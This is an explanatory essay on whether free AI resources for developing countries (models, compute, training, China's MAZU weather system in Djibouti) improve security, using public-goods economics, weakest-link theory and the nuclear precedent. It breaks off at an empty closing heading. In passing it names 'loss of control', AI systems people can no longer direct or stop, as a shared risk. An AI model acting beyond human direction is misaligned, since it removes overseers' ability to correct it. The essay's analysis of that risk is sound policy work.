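# AI public goods for developing countries as a means of security governance

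## What counts as an AI public good, and whose security is meant

Governments and the United Nations use "AI public goods" to mean artificial-intelligence resources that a provider offers for wide use without charging a market price. The term covers downloadable models, datasets, computing power, training courses and tools for testing whether an AI system is safe. Governments, companies and international bodies offer all of these to developing countries, usually citing development and sometimes security as well. The security argument is that a country that can run and regulate AI for itself will lose less to cybercrime and natural disasters and is less likely to become a base for attacks on others. Sceptics think the offers mainly win customers and political allies for the provider. The dispute is hard to settle because "public good" and "security" each have several meanings, and many of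 the resources are not public goods as economists define them.

Djibouti, a small country on the Horn of Africa, received one such offer. In July 2025 China's weather service gave it an AI system that warns cities of dangerous weather, one of a family of systems called MAZU, which went into operation that December. A second version followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the China Meteorological Administration's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti* (2026), the upgrade adds a compact terminal with its own chips and forecasting models, improves the forecast's resolution from 9 kilometres to 3, and updates a three-day forecast every six hours. The upgrade is due to enter service at the end of 2026, and China will support MAZU in 30 countries over five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning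 system expands overseas application* (2026). Djibouti pays no market price for the system, but whether it has received a public good depends on two other properties.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if somebody can keep people from using it at a reasonable cost. The economist Paul Samuelson expressed rivalry in a pair of equations in 1954. Let X be the total amount of a good and xᵢ the amount that person i consumes. For a private good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, so whatever one person takes is unavailable to the others. For a public good, xᵢ = X for every person, so each consumes the whole amount. If a laboratory occupies 300 chips of a 1,000-chip cluster, 700 remain for everyone else, but if it downloads a model, other laboratories can still download all of it.

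Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) illustrates them with cases from international affairs, and each kind has a counterpart in AI.

| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | International example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | A cross-border oil reserve | Compute; a place on a training course |
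| Club | No | Yes | Satellite networks, academic journals | A model reached only through an account |
| Common | Yes | No | Ocean fish stocks | A free demonstration server without a login, which slows as users crowd in |
| Public | No | No | A stable climate, disease eradication | Published model weights; published safety research |

These definitions don't depend on price, so a free meal is still a private good. Both properties vary by degree, and a resource can move from one row to another when servers fill up or a provider changes its terms of access.

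### How the resources on offer sort

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, comes closest to a pure public good. Downloads do not use it up, and once copies sit on computers in many countries, the developer cannot practically recall them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it can be enforced only against people a court can reach. Only the versions already released are public in this sense, and the developer may keep the next one private. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists from July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave two reasons why observers doubted that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models: training costs push them towards paid, closed products, and more powerful models are more dangerous to release. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati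 of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cited media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models. Running a model also takes hardware and skill, which are both rival, so an open licence falls short of real access, as Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*.

A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, and users send it requests over the internet. While there is enough capacity, one more user barely affects the others. But the provider can close an account, block a country, change the model or start charging, so a hosted model is a club good even when access is free. If demand exceeds capacity, it also becomes rival, and the provider decides whose requests wait. The power to exclude can be protective, because a company that catches someone planning an attack with its model can cut that person off, while nobody can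 cut off a person using downloaded weights. It also gives the company, and any government with authority over the company, leverage over a ministry that has built its services around the model.

Like published weights, open datasets are easy to copy and impractical to recall. But data on crop prices or a spoken language lose value when nobody updates them, and the labour of updating is rival. Access to medical records and other sensitive data often requires an application, which makes them a club good.

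Compute, the chips and data-centre capacity on which AI systems train and run, is a private good. When one team is using a processor, no other team can use it, and the owner of the data centre decides who may log in. Blomquist and colleagues class compute, research funding and specialist talent as both rival and excludable. A donor who gives compute away changes who pays for it, but it remains rival, and such a transfer is ordinarily called aid. How secure the recipient's access is depends on the form of the gift. A server at a university stays there if relations with the donor worsen, though it will need electricity and spare parts. Cloud credits expire, or the provider can revoke them. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, however, counts compute among the elements of "AI openness", as Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports,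 because it defines openness by public availability and ease of access.

Places on training courses are also private goods, since a place filled by one official is closed to another. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places over five years, which would come to ten per country per year if spread evenly over 100 countries. China's weather service has a separate quota of training for 2,000 people, 100 scholarships and 50 visiting posts over three years, according to China Daily's *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'*. Trainees can teach colleagues what they have learned without losing it, so a training programme can produce something non-rival, but only if the trainees stay in relevant jobs and pass on what they know. A count of places filled does not show whether they do either.

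Safety research and evaluation tools (tests that measure what a model can do and how it fails) are public goods once their makers publish them. A published test protocol is as useful to a regulator in Nairobi as to one in London, but few people have the skills to apply it. States are also reluctant to share some safety work. Blomquist and colleagues divide safety work into two kinds. Some can be separated from making AI more powerful, such as tools that detect harmful content, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Other work is bound up with making AI more powerful, such as research on aligning advanced models with human intentions. They give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, where progress may improve oversight but also enable more capable and riskier applications. A government that regards a technique as an advantage over rivals has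 a reason to keep it secret, and the technique remains excludable while it is secret.

The Djibouti system mixes several of these kinds. Its terminal is hardware, which is a private good. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* describes MAZU as a combination of cloud services, observations from China's Fengyun satellites and AI forecasting, so part of what users receive is a service that its operator could suspend. A related product that China launched in July 2026 combines hardware and software in one box. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *CMA unveils MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box to boost global early warning capabilities* (2026), users can supply the box with satellite data over the internet, through Fengyun ground stations or by a Chinese broadcast service. Without the data, it would lose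 most of its use. The warning itself most clearly meets the economist's definition of a public good, because once it goes out by radio or telephone, one resident can hear it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily keep a neighbour from acting on it.

### The certifier's definition and the diplomat's

A good can pass the economist's test without being useful or safe, as a published recipe for a nerve agent would. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that certifies open software, data, content and AI systems, applies a test that is more demanding in some respects. Its *Digital Public Goods Standard* has nine indicators, and a product must be relevant to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, carry an open licence, avoid dependence on closed components and do no harm by design.

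For AI systems, the Alliance's chief technology officer, Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, set out what a developer has to hand over:

- the data used to train, validate and test the system, under an open-data licence;
- the code for preparing the data and for training, testing and running the model, under an approved open-source licence;
- the model's architecture and its parameters, likewise on open terms;
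- documentation of intended uses, performance, known weaknesses and the origin of the data;
- evidence of how the developer considered bias, misuse, security and effects on vulnerable groups, and of what the developer did about any harm identified.

The requirement for open training data excludes most well-known open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters but not the data. In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed 243 digital public goods, three of them AI systems. In *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, Alliance staff acknowledged that a high bar might admit fewer systems, but worried that a laxer rule for AI would undermine open data as a category of its own. *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* (Gimpel and Mirón Torres, 2026) defends the pass-or-fail threshold against a proposal by Stinckwich and colleagues to describe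 degrees of openness instead, and confirms that the Alliance was reviewing the data clause after its first year. Governments have not settled the vocabulary either. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a document on shared terms for AI openness, which the Open Source Initiative (2026), the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had helped to draft.

For security, the limits of the certificate matter more than the dispute over data. Certification is evidence about openness and the developer's precautions, but it does not show that anyone became safer. The Alliance reviews a product's design and does not evaluate local implementations, so its review would not cover a certified model running on a badly defended government server or one abused by a police force.

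The Chinese government uses the term more broadly. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI as a whole "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese text may be more cautious. In an independent translation by the newsletter Sinocism, AI "can also serve as" such a good. A year later, Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) said that AI "should be" such a good and tied this to eight initiatives, including ones on data, computing power and the training of specialists. In his Shanghai speech, Xi said that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", then listed diplomatic achievements: a governance initiative, a UN resolution on capacity building, an action plan, a cooperation initiative and the campaign to found WAICO, a new intergovernmental organisation for AI based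 in Shanghai.

By the economist's definition, these are different kinds of goods. Anybody may read and cite a UN resolution, an organisation can reserve its benefits for its members, and computing power is rival, meaning that one user's share is unavailable to others. The Chinese phrase is used to say that AI should be available to all countries and to claim credit for making it so. UN officials can use the term just as loosely. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, urges governments to promote "AI as a public good", meaning that AI should be accessible, equitable and beneficial for everyone. Such usage is not dishonest, but it reveals little about what a recipient holds, which depends on who can withdraw the resource and who goes without when somebody else uses it.

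### AI as a public good and AI safety as a public good

In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere, published a study that separates two ideas the diplomatic language conflates. One is that AI technology is a global public good, because it could help every country with disease, climate change and poverty. The other is that AI safety is a global public good, by which they mean the measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems.

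Governments can deny AI technology to other countries, which weakens the case for calling it a public good, as the researchers acknowledge. They cite the United States' orders of January 2025 as a move in that direction. Such restrictions could divide the world into haves and have-nots. AI safety fits the definition of a public good better. If the makers of a powerful model prevent it from causing a catastrophe that would cross borders, countries that paid nothing towards the effort are protected too, and protecting one country doesn't reduce the protection of another. But as with other public goods, companies and states spend too little because each hopes to profit from the efforts of others. A company bears the whole cost of its precautions and gets only a fraction of the benefit.

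The study treats safe and controllable AI as a public good, even though much safety work is proprietary, by distinguishing the good from the tools that produce it. Safe AI would benefit everyone, while the standards, laboratories and specialists needed to achieve it may be rival or excludable, as vaccines are even though the eradication of a disease is not. The researchers are more troubled by political objections. Calling safety everybody's responsibility may let the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems avoid accountability. Developing countries may suspect that safety rules will hold back their economies, as many of them feared emissions limits would. Critics of climate diplomacy have also argued that framing a problem in terms of global public goods can lead to uniform duties when countries did not cause the problem equally.

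Whether giving AI to a developing country also provides safety is a factual question. A free model that helps a bank find holes in its software may also help a thief find them. The study's concept of safety is narrower than what providers promise. Flood warnings in Djibouti, for example, protect people but have nothing to do with accidents or misuse of AI. Judging the promises therefore requires a broader definition of security and a statement of whose security is meant.

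### Whose security

The recipient country's own security means the protection of its people and institutions from threats such as cybercrime, disasters and violent unrest. Improvements can often be measured. Evaluators can compare deaths and losses in storms of similar strength before and after a weather forecasting system began to operate, ideally alongside similar countries without one. For a cybersecurity course, they can measure how long an agency takes to detect and contain an intrusion. Unrest needs more careful measurement, because a government may count silencing its opponents as security. Deaths from political violence are a better measure than the number of protests that police disperse. An assessment should also count the risks of dependence. As an example of what can happen when many countries rely on a few suppliers, UNCTAD cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike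 that crashed about 8.5 million Microsoft-operated systems in July 2024.

Shared international security concerns dangers that cross borders: misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, the spread of weapons, war between states, and loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. Xi spoke of "common security" in this sense and called for measures to prevent loss of control. According to Arcesati in DigiChina's forum, this was the first time he is known to have mentioned that risk for AI specifically. She also warned that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which danger a speaker means. Researchers can measure misuse by testing how much more an attacker achieves with a free model than without it, or by counting attacks on other countries launched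 from a recipient's networks. War and loss of control are harder to measure. Wars between states are too rare for any single programme to visibly change their number, and evaluators have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether recipients report AI incidents to other governments or enforce rules against dangerous uses.

The provider's own national security consists of its military position, its intelligence, the loyalty of its partners and its lead over rivals. Possible measures include how often a recipient votes with the provider at the United Nations, what share of the recipient's networks and AI services runs on the provider's technology, and whether the provider's forces gain access to ports or bases. Xi objected to placing one country's security above that of others. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer read China's support for open models as an opportunity to make other countries depend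 on Chinese technology. The same charge applies to an American company offering free cloud credits. Djibouti hosts military bases of both China and the United States, and good relations with its government benefit both powers, whatever the motive for a particular gift.

A provider can act out of self-interest and still benefit others. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor or set of actors that gains enough from a public good to supply it even if nobody else contributes. A great power that hardens foreign networks to protect its own may also protect everyone else. But the interests of providers and recipients can also conflict. A provider that can switch off a hosted model can stop an attacker, which benefits many countries, but it can also use that power to put pressure on governments that use the model. This is a threat to recipients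 whose hospitals or police rely on it.

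## Theory: when helping less protected countries makes everyone safer

When a great power hardens a foreign network, it may protect third countries too or only the network's owner, depending partly on how countries' protective efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the good that the smallest contributor provides, while under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the level that the largest provides.

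### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian explains the three rules with a city under siege. The city's safety may depend on the total work of everyone building its wall. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the height of the wall there. If the city has several walls and needs only one to hold, it depends on the best wall.

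The same rules apply to countries. Suppose countries A and B each have a protection level of 0.9, where 1 is complete protection, and country C has a level of 0.3. A donor can either raise C's level by 0.2 or raise A's by 0.1, which would make A's protection complete.

| How protection combines | At the start | After C rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | After A rises from 0.9 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
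| Weakest link (minimum) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Helping C raises the minimum from 0.3 to 0.5, so all three countries benefit under the weakest-link rule. None benefits under the best-shot rule, because the maximum stays at 0.9. The weakest-link benefit disappears if a fourth country, D, is also at 0.3, since helping C alone then leaves the minimum unchanged.

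Many real cases lie between the sum and the minimum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original article, gives a formula for them. It is a weighted sum in which the weights decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three countries start at a joint level of 0.54. Helping C raises it to 0.66, while helping A raises it to 0.55. So C can deserve priority even when the stronger countries' efforts also count.

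Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, applied the rules to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they occur. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine was a best-shot good, since research in the United States supplied that knowledge to the world. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because it fails if the disease survives anywhere.

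Smallpox is Barrett's most striking case. Eradication took about $98 million in international assistance and brought the world benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Discounting future benefits at 3 per cent a year, he puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1. That ratio excludes spending by the poor countries where smallpox remained, which covered about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. Including it would lower the ratio to roughly 150 to 1. Despite these returns, rich countries gave little beyond their mandatory contributions, and the campaign nearly failed.

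The rules also affect how much each country contributes. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in a public good tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that contributes too little lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, whereas under the best-shot rule it can rely on another country's contribution. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this ordering.

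A country that is the weakest link may still be acting sensibly. In Varian's model, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. A poor country with few online services has little to lose from an intrusion and may have to pay a lot for specialists, so low protection can be its best choice. The same model implies that A and B would also stop at 0.3, since any effort above the minimum is wasted. Rich countries protect themselves far better than that, which shows that much of the benefit of protection goes to the country that invests in it. A pure weakest-link model therefore overstates how much A and B depend on C.

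### Which AI risks depend on the least protected

Cybercrime havens come fairly close to the weakest-link pattern. A gang that can attack from anywhere over the internet will prefer a country whose police cannot trace it, and better policing elsewhere does not remove that refuge. But the victims' own defences also matter, so descending weights describe the problem better than a strict minimum. If C improves from 0.3 to 0.5 and D remains at 0.3, gangs may move from C to D, and a donor who measures crime only in C will mistake the move for a reduction in crime.

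Disease surveillance fits the pattern more closely, and it matters for AI because models that help with biology could also help someone produce a pathogen. Barrett classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, such as by stockpiling vaccines. AI tools that help a poor country's clinics spot an unusual outbreak would raise the minimum level of protection. However, a country can be a weak link because of its government's choices. Barrett cites China's concealment of the SARS outbreak, which let the disease spread abroad while other countries lost time to prepare. Better detection equipment would not have solved that problem, or the gap in the international health rules then in force, which obliged governments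 to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

Safety research is largely a best-shot good. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. If one laboratory finds and publishes a method that works for advanced models, others do not have to rediscover it. Research effort should therefore be concentrated where the skills are, but places that lack those skills need help applying the results.

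Loss of control at a leading laboratory follows the weakest-link rule within a small group. If any one of the companies able to build a dangerous system is careless, the care of the others may not prevent harm. Most developing countries have no such company. If the only laboratories that matter are in A and B, raising C from 0.3 to 0.5, for example by training its officials, does not reduce this risk. The group may grow, though. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, many more organisations will be able to afford a system in a few years that only a few companies can afford today, and oversight in more countries will start to matter.

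Common safety standards are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat them as an aggregate effort, in which wider participation improves the result. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Where that happens, the country with the laxest rules sets the effective standard, as in the weakest-link case.

### When aid is in the donor's interest

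A donor that cares only about its own safety can pay for protection itself, or it can give money to a poorer country and rely on that country to spend some of it on protection. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, worked out when giving the money makes sense.

If the two countries' contributions to a shared good are added together and both countries are equally efficient, aid does not change the total. Suppose the donor spends 10 on the good and the recipient spends 4. If the donor gives the recipient 2, the recipient raises its spending to 6, the donor cuts its own to 8, and the total remains 14. Economists call this the neutrality theorem. It does not hold when one country can produce the good more cheaply. The donor should then pay the recipient to produce the good if the recipient is more efficient, and otherwise produce it itself.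 Under the best-shot rule, a self-interested donor should transfer nothing and spend the money on its own effort.

Under the weakest-link rule, aid can leave both sides better off, because the donor cannot raise the minimum alone. The condition is demanding, however. Let s be the share of each extra unit of income that the recipient spends on protection. When the donor transfers one unit, the recipient's protection rises by s. The donor must match that rise to benefit from it, so it gives up 1 + s in total and gains s in shared protection. Aid therefore pays if the donor values a unit of protection at more than

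(1 + s) / s

units of other consumption. If the recipient spends a fifth of the money on protection, the threshold is 6. If it spends all of the money on protection, the threshold falls to 2. A donor that is already well protected for domestic reasons does not need to match anything, which lowers the two thresholds to 5 and 1.

This is a reason to give protection in kind, such as security software or the services of an incident-response team, instead of general budget support. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) reaches a compatible result for participants who do not know one another's costs, finding that all of them benefit if protection becomes cheaper for even one. Gifts in kind do not fully solve the problem, however, because a government that receives free security software can cut its own security budget by the same amount. Jayaraman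 and Kanbur point out that tying aid to a purpose requires contracts and a credible threat to stop paying, and that a donor who cares about the recipient's welfare will find it hard to carry out that threat.

The theory supports published AI safety research that the most capable laboratories carry out at home, together with direct help for countries where criminals find refuge or outbreaks go unnoticed. It gives no self-interested reason to supply computing power to a country whose weakness is its police force. Not every improvement abroad is a global public good, either. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, grants that weakest-link goods give each country a reason to support the stability of the others, but accuses Barrett of stretching the framework to cover human rights. His test is whether people everywhere recognise an outcome as a benefit whatever their moral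 views. Stopping a pandemic easily passes this test, but "stability" may not if it includes keeping an unpopular government in power.

### From development to security, and from security to development

Chinese scholars and officials often make a broader claim, that economic development itself produces security. Liu and Xu (2025), two scholars at the School of Marxism of a university in Chengdu, give a full version of this claim in *China's Approach and Strategic Practices in Advancing Global AI Security Governance*. They place AI within the Global Security Initiative, the Chinese government's programme for promoting its principles for international security. The programme calls for security that is common to all countries, comprehensive in subject, cooperative in method and sustainable over time.

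Liu and Xu base their case for sustainability on the principle that development and security depend on each other. They argue that countries that fall behind in AI become anxious about their safety, and that a world in which the poor grow poorer cannot remain stable. Better data, models and computing power would give each country the technical means to protect itself, and wider use of AI in medicine, manufacturing and other industries would strengthen its economy and supply chains. They conclude that richer countries should provide technical assistance so that poorer ones can share the benefits of AI and deal with its risks.

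Liu and Xu then give examples of the "AI security public goods" they say China supplies. These include government action plans and guidelines, a supercomputing centre that China donated to Zimbabwe, AI security centres that the Chinese company Sangfor has set up in several Southeast Asian countries, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law", a proposal for balancing safety against performance. Of these, only the plans, the guidelines and the proposal are public goods in the economic sense.

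Several steps between the gift and world security remain unproved. The supercomputer has to work, and Zimbabweans have to use it for something that protects people or raises incomes. Liu and Xu write that it has markedly improved the country's computing capacity and is helping it strengthen its AI security, but they give no figures on use, attacks or losses. They also credit Sangfor's centres with large improvements in detecting and responding to threats, again without a measurement or a comparison with similar networks elsewhere. They support their examples only with a report by the state news agency Xinhua and a collection of cases on the website of China's planning ministry.

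The next step in the argument is that development reduces conflict or crime. People with better prospects plausibly have less reason to join a gang or a rebellion, but Liu and Xu treat the link as a principle and do not test it. Growth can also create new targets, as when a country moves its tax records and hospitals online.

The final step of the argument, from the recipient's security to everyone else's, relies on the premise that AI risks cross borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign specialists, says that regulation by individual countries struggles to contain the risks, "yet no nation can remain unaffected". That claim needs qualifying. The same report notes that the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 cyber incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322, or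 about 3 per cent, were cross-border attacks affecting several member states. An attack on a single country may still come from abroad, so the true international share could be much larger. But many incidents do most of their damage in one country, and preventing those mainly benefits that country.

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) reverse the direction of the argument, contending that investment in safety makes development possible. Attacks are costly, so preventing them protects growth. Ransomware that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica in 2022 cost the country about 2.4 per cent of its annual output. Safety also creates trust, which attracts users and investors. Wiaterek and colleagues attribute part of the success of M-PESA, Kenya's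 mobile-money service, to customers' trust in its security and institutional backing. As a warning, they cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced electricity, in their view because its planners neglected local risks.

The cases make the argument plausible but do not prove it. The Costa Rican losses show how much a successful attack can cost, but not that any particular safety programme would have prevented it. M-PESA also offered a cheap way to send money, and without a similar but less secure service for comparison, nobody can tell how much of its growth came from trust. The Brookings argument has a practical advantage over the Chinese one because it starts with protection, which evaluators can measure within a year or two. In Liu and Xu's argument, a whole economy has to develop before security improves. If both arguments are right,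 safety and growth reinforce each other. The reverse could also happen, with attacks discouraging investment and poverty leaving a country no money for defence.

### When a gift also helps attackers

The main objection to providing AI as a security measure is that it may help a country's attackers as well as its defenders. In 2023 Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, considered an international partnership that would spread access to advanced AI, with the vaccine alliance Gavi as one precedent. They named the technology's dual-use nature as an obstacle. AI systems that speed up the search for drugs could already devise dangerous chemicals, and the harm from misuse in one country could reach others. They also doubted that underserved societies could make good use of the systems without better education and infrastructure. Those shortages add to the danger,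 because a well-organised criminal group may start using a free model before an understaffed ministry does.

A related difficulty is that safety research overlaps with work that makes AI more powerful, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". A more reliable system is less likely to fail, but it is also more useful for whatever its user has in mind. Techniques for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors may also advance general ability. The overlap allows developers to present capability gains as safety gains, which is known as "safety-washing". The overlap particularly affects best-shot goods, because a published discovery reaches careless and hostile users as quickly as careful ones.

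A simple model makes the objection precise. Let p be the probability that someone attacks a country in a given year, d the probability that its defences stop the attack, and L the loss if they fail. The expected harm is

H = p(1 − d)L.

In a hypothetical country with p = 0.10, d = 0.4 and L = 100, expected harm is 0.10 × 0.6 × 100 = 6. If aid raises d to 0.6, expected harm becomes p × 0.4 × 100, or 40p, which is below 6 only if p is below 0.15. The country is therefore safer if the aid raises the probability of attack to 0.12, but less safe if the aid raises it to 0.18.

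To find the general condition, write p′, d′ and L′ for the values after the gift. Harm falls if p′(1 − d′)L′ is less than p(1 − d)L. When the loss stays the same, L cancels out, and dividing both sides by p(1 − d′) gives

p′/p < (1 − d)/(1 − d′).

The right-hand side is the share of attacks that got through before the improvement in defence, divided by the share that gets through now. In the example it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the probability of attack can rise by up to half before the benefit disappears. The same improvement leaves a less protected country with a smaller margin for extra attacks. Raising d from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a limit of 1.4, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a limit of 2.

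Development can also use up the margin by increasing L. If the gift raises d to 0.6 and leaves p at 0.10, but encourages the country to put so much online that L grows from 100 to 150, expected harm is again 6. The country may still prefer this outcome because it has gained the services, but it is no safer in the sense Liu and Xu need.

An open-weight model may help attackers everywhere while improving defence only where somebody deploys it, so helping one country can increase harm in others. Suppose two countries each start with an expected harm of 6. One receives the model along with training and raises d to 0.6, the other gets no help and stays at 0.4, and p rises to 0.12 in both. Harm falls to 4.8 in the first country and rises to 7.2 in the second, so the total stays at 12. With two unaided neighbours instead of one, the total would rise from 18 to 19.2.

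Attackers also respond to defence, which the model leaves out by treating p and d as separate numbers. Varian's paper includes a contest in which each side chooses its effort, and the result depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to lose or win. The attacker gives up if this ratio is lower for the defender, but if it is higher, the defender must do its utmost and the attacker keeps attacking. Halving both sides' costs does not change which side has the advantage. A tool helps the defender only if it lowers the defender's costs by a larger proportion than the attacker's, so ease of use for a ministry's staff can matter as much as the power of the AI model.

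### Replies to the objection

Supporters of provision can answer that donors should choose defensive goods first. Secure backups, incident-response training and tools that detect harmful content raise d with little effect on p, so almost any improvement reduces harm. But they may achieve less than a general-purpose model. Suppose a defensive package raises d from 0.4 to 0.5 and leaves p at 0.10, which brings harm down to 5. The general model raises d to 0.6 and does better only if p stays below 0.125. The defensive package is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows how much attackers will gain. It is harder to decide what counts as defensive. Blomquist and colleagues classify testing frameworks as safety tools that donors can separate from capability, but not evaluation methods that require sophisticated AI reasoning. A scanner that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network is defensive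 only while its user has permission to fix them.

Another answer is staged access, in which the provider lets vetted defenders use a system before the public can, or shares sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest. Suppose that a full release would raise d to 0.6 and p to 0.16, for a harm of 6.4, which is worse than the 6 without the gift. If defenders alone have access for the first six months, harm runs at an annual rate of 4 during that time and 6.4 afterwards, so only the first year, with an average of 5.2, is better than having no gift. Staging brings a lasting benefit only if defenders use their head start to raise d above 0.625, the point at which harm returns to 6. Countries with few specialists are the least likely to manage that in six months, so they may need a longer lead or help from outside experts.

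Staged release also depends on excluding some users, which turns a public good into a club good. The provider can attach conditions to access, much as nuclear suppliers have exchanged technology for restraint, but it also decides who counts as a defender and gains some leverage over those it admits. Once someone else publishes a comparable model, the delay no longer keeps the capability from attackers.

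The most persuasive reply is that attackers will improve whether or not a particular donor acts, so a donor should compare the future with the gift to the future without it, not to the past. Suppose p will rise from 0.10 to 0.16 in any case. Without help, harm grows from 6 to 9.6. With a gift that raises d to 0.6 and adds nothing to the threat, it grows only to 6.4. Comparing harm before and after the gift would make the programme look like a failure, although it prevented a third of the harm. The break-even condition still holds, but p now stands for the probability of attack without the gift, so the limit on the probability with the gift rises from 0.15 to 0.24.

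This reply works well for a donor that supplies training or security tools to a country already under attack. It works less well for a company whose own model release raised the threat from 0.10 to 0.16. For that company, the calculation should start at 0.10 and include both the model and the defensive help, which gives a harm of 6.4, up from the original 6. The company can object that attackers already had equally good models, in which case its release added little to p. Experiments are needed to measure how much a free model helps an attacker.

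## The nuclear precedent: access to technology in return for restraint

A provider that cannot foresee how a country will use its AI can ask for promises in return for access. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several bargains in which developing countries would receive models, computing power or money in exchange for adopting safety rules and helping to keep dangerous systems from spreading. The idea comes from nuclear energy, where governments have traded technology for restraint since the 1950s. Political scientists disagree about whether these exchanges slowed or sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

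### The nuclear bargain

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States would promote peaceful uses of atomic energy while limiting the danger from weapons, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has both tasks. Its technical-cooperation programme gives members training, equipment and expert advice, while its inspectors check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but has no power to punish it.

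The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into law. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and Article IV affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to *At What Cost Perfection?*, they also demanded disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers in return, and they refused to accept discrimination in civilian technology on top of discrimination in weapons. Article IV can therefore cover plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel, although both processes can supply material for bombs.

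Suppliers later asked for more restraint in return for nuclear technology. From 1978 the United States exported it only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. In a 2009 agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates promised not to make nuclear fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* recounts how American negotiators later obtained the same promise from Taiwan.

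Iran shows how both sides can fail to keep such a bargain. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspections and UN sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance, and Iran began to abandon its commitments as the United States tightened its sanctions.

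### What AI researchers propose

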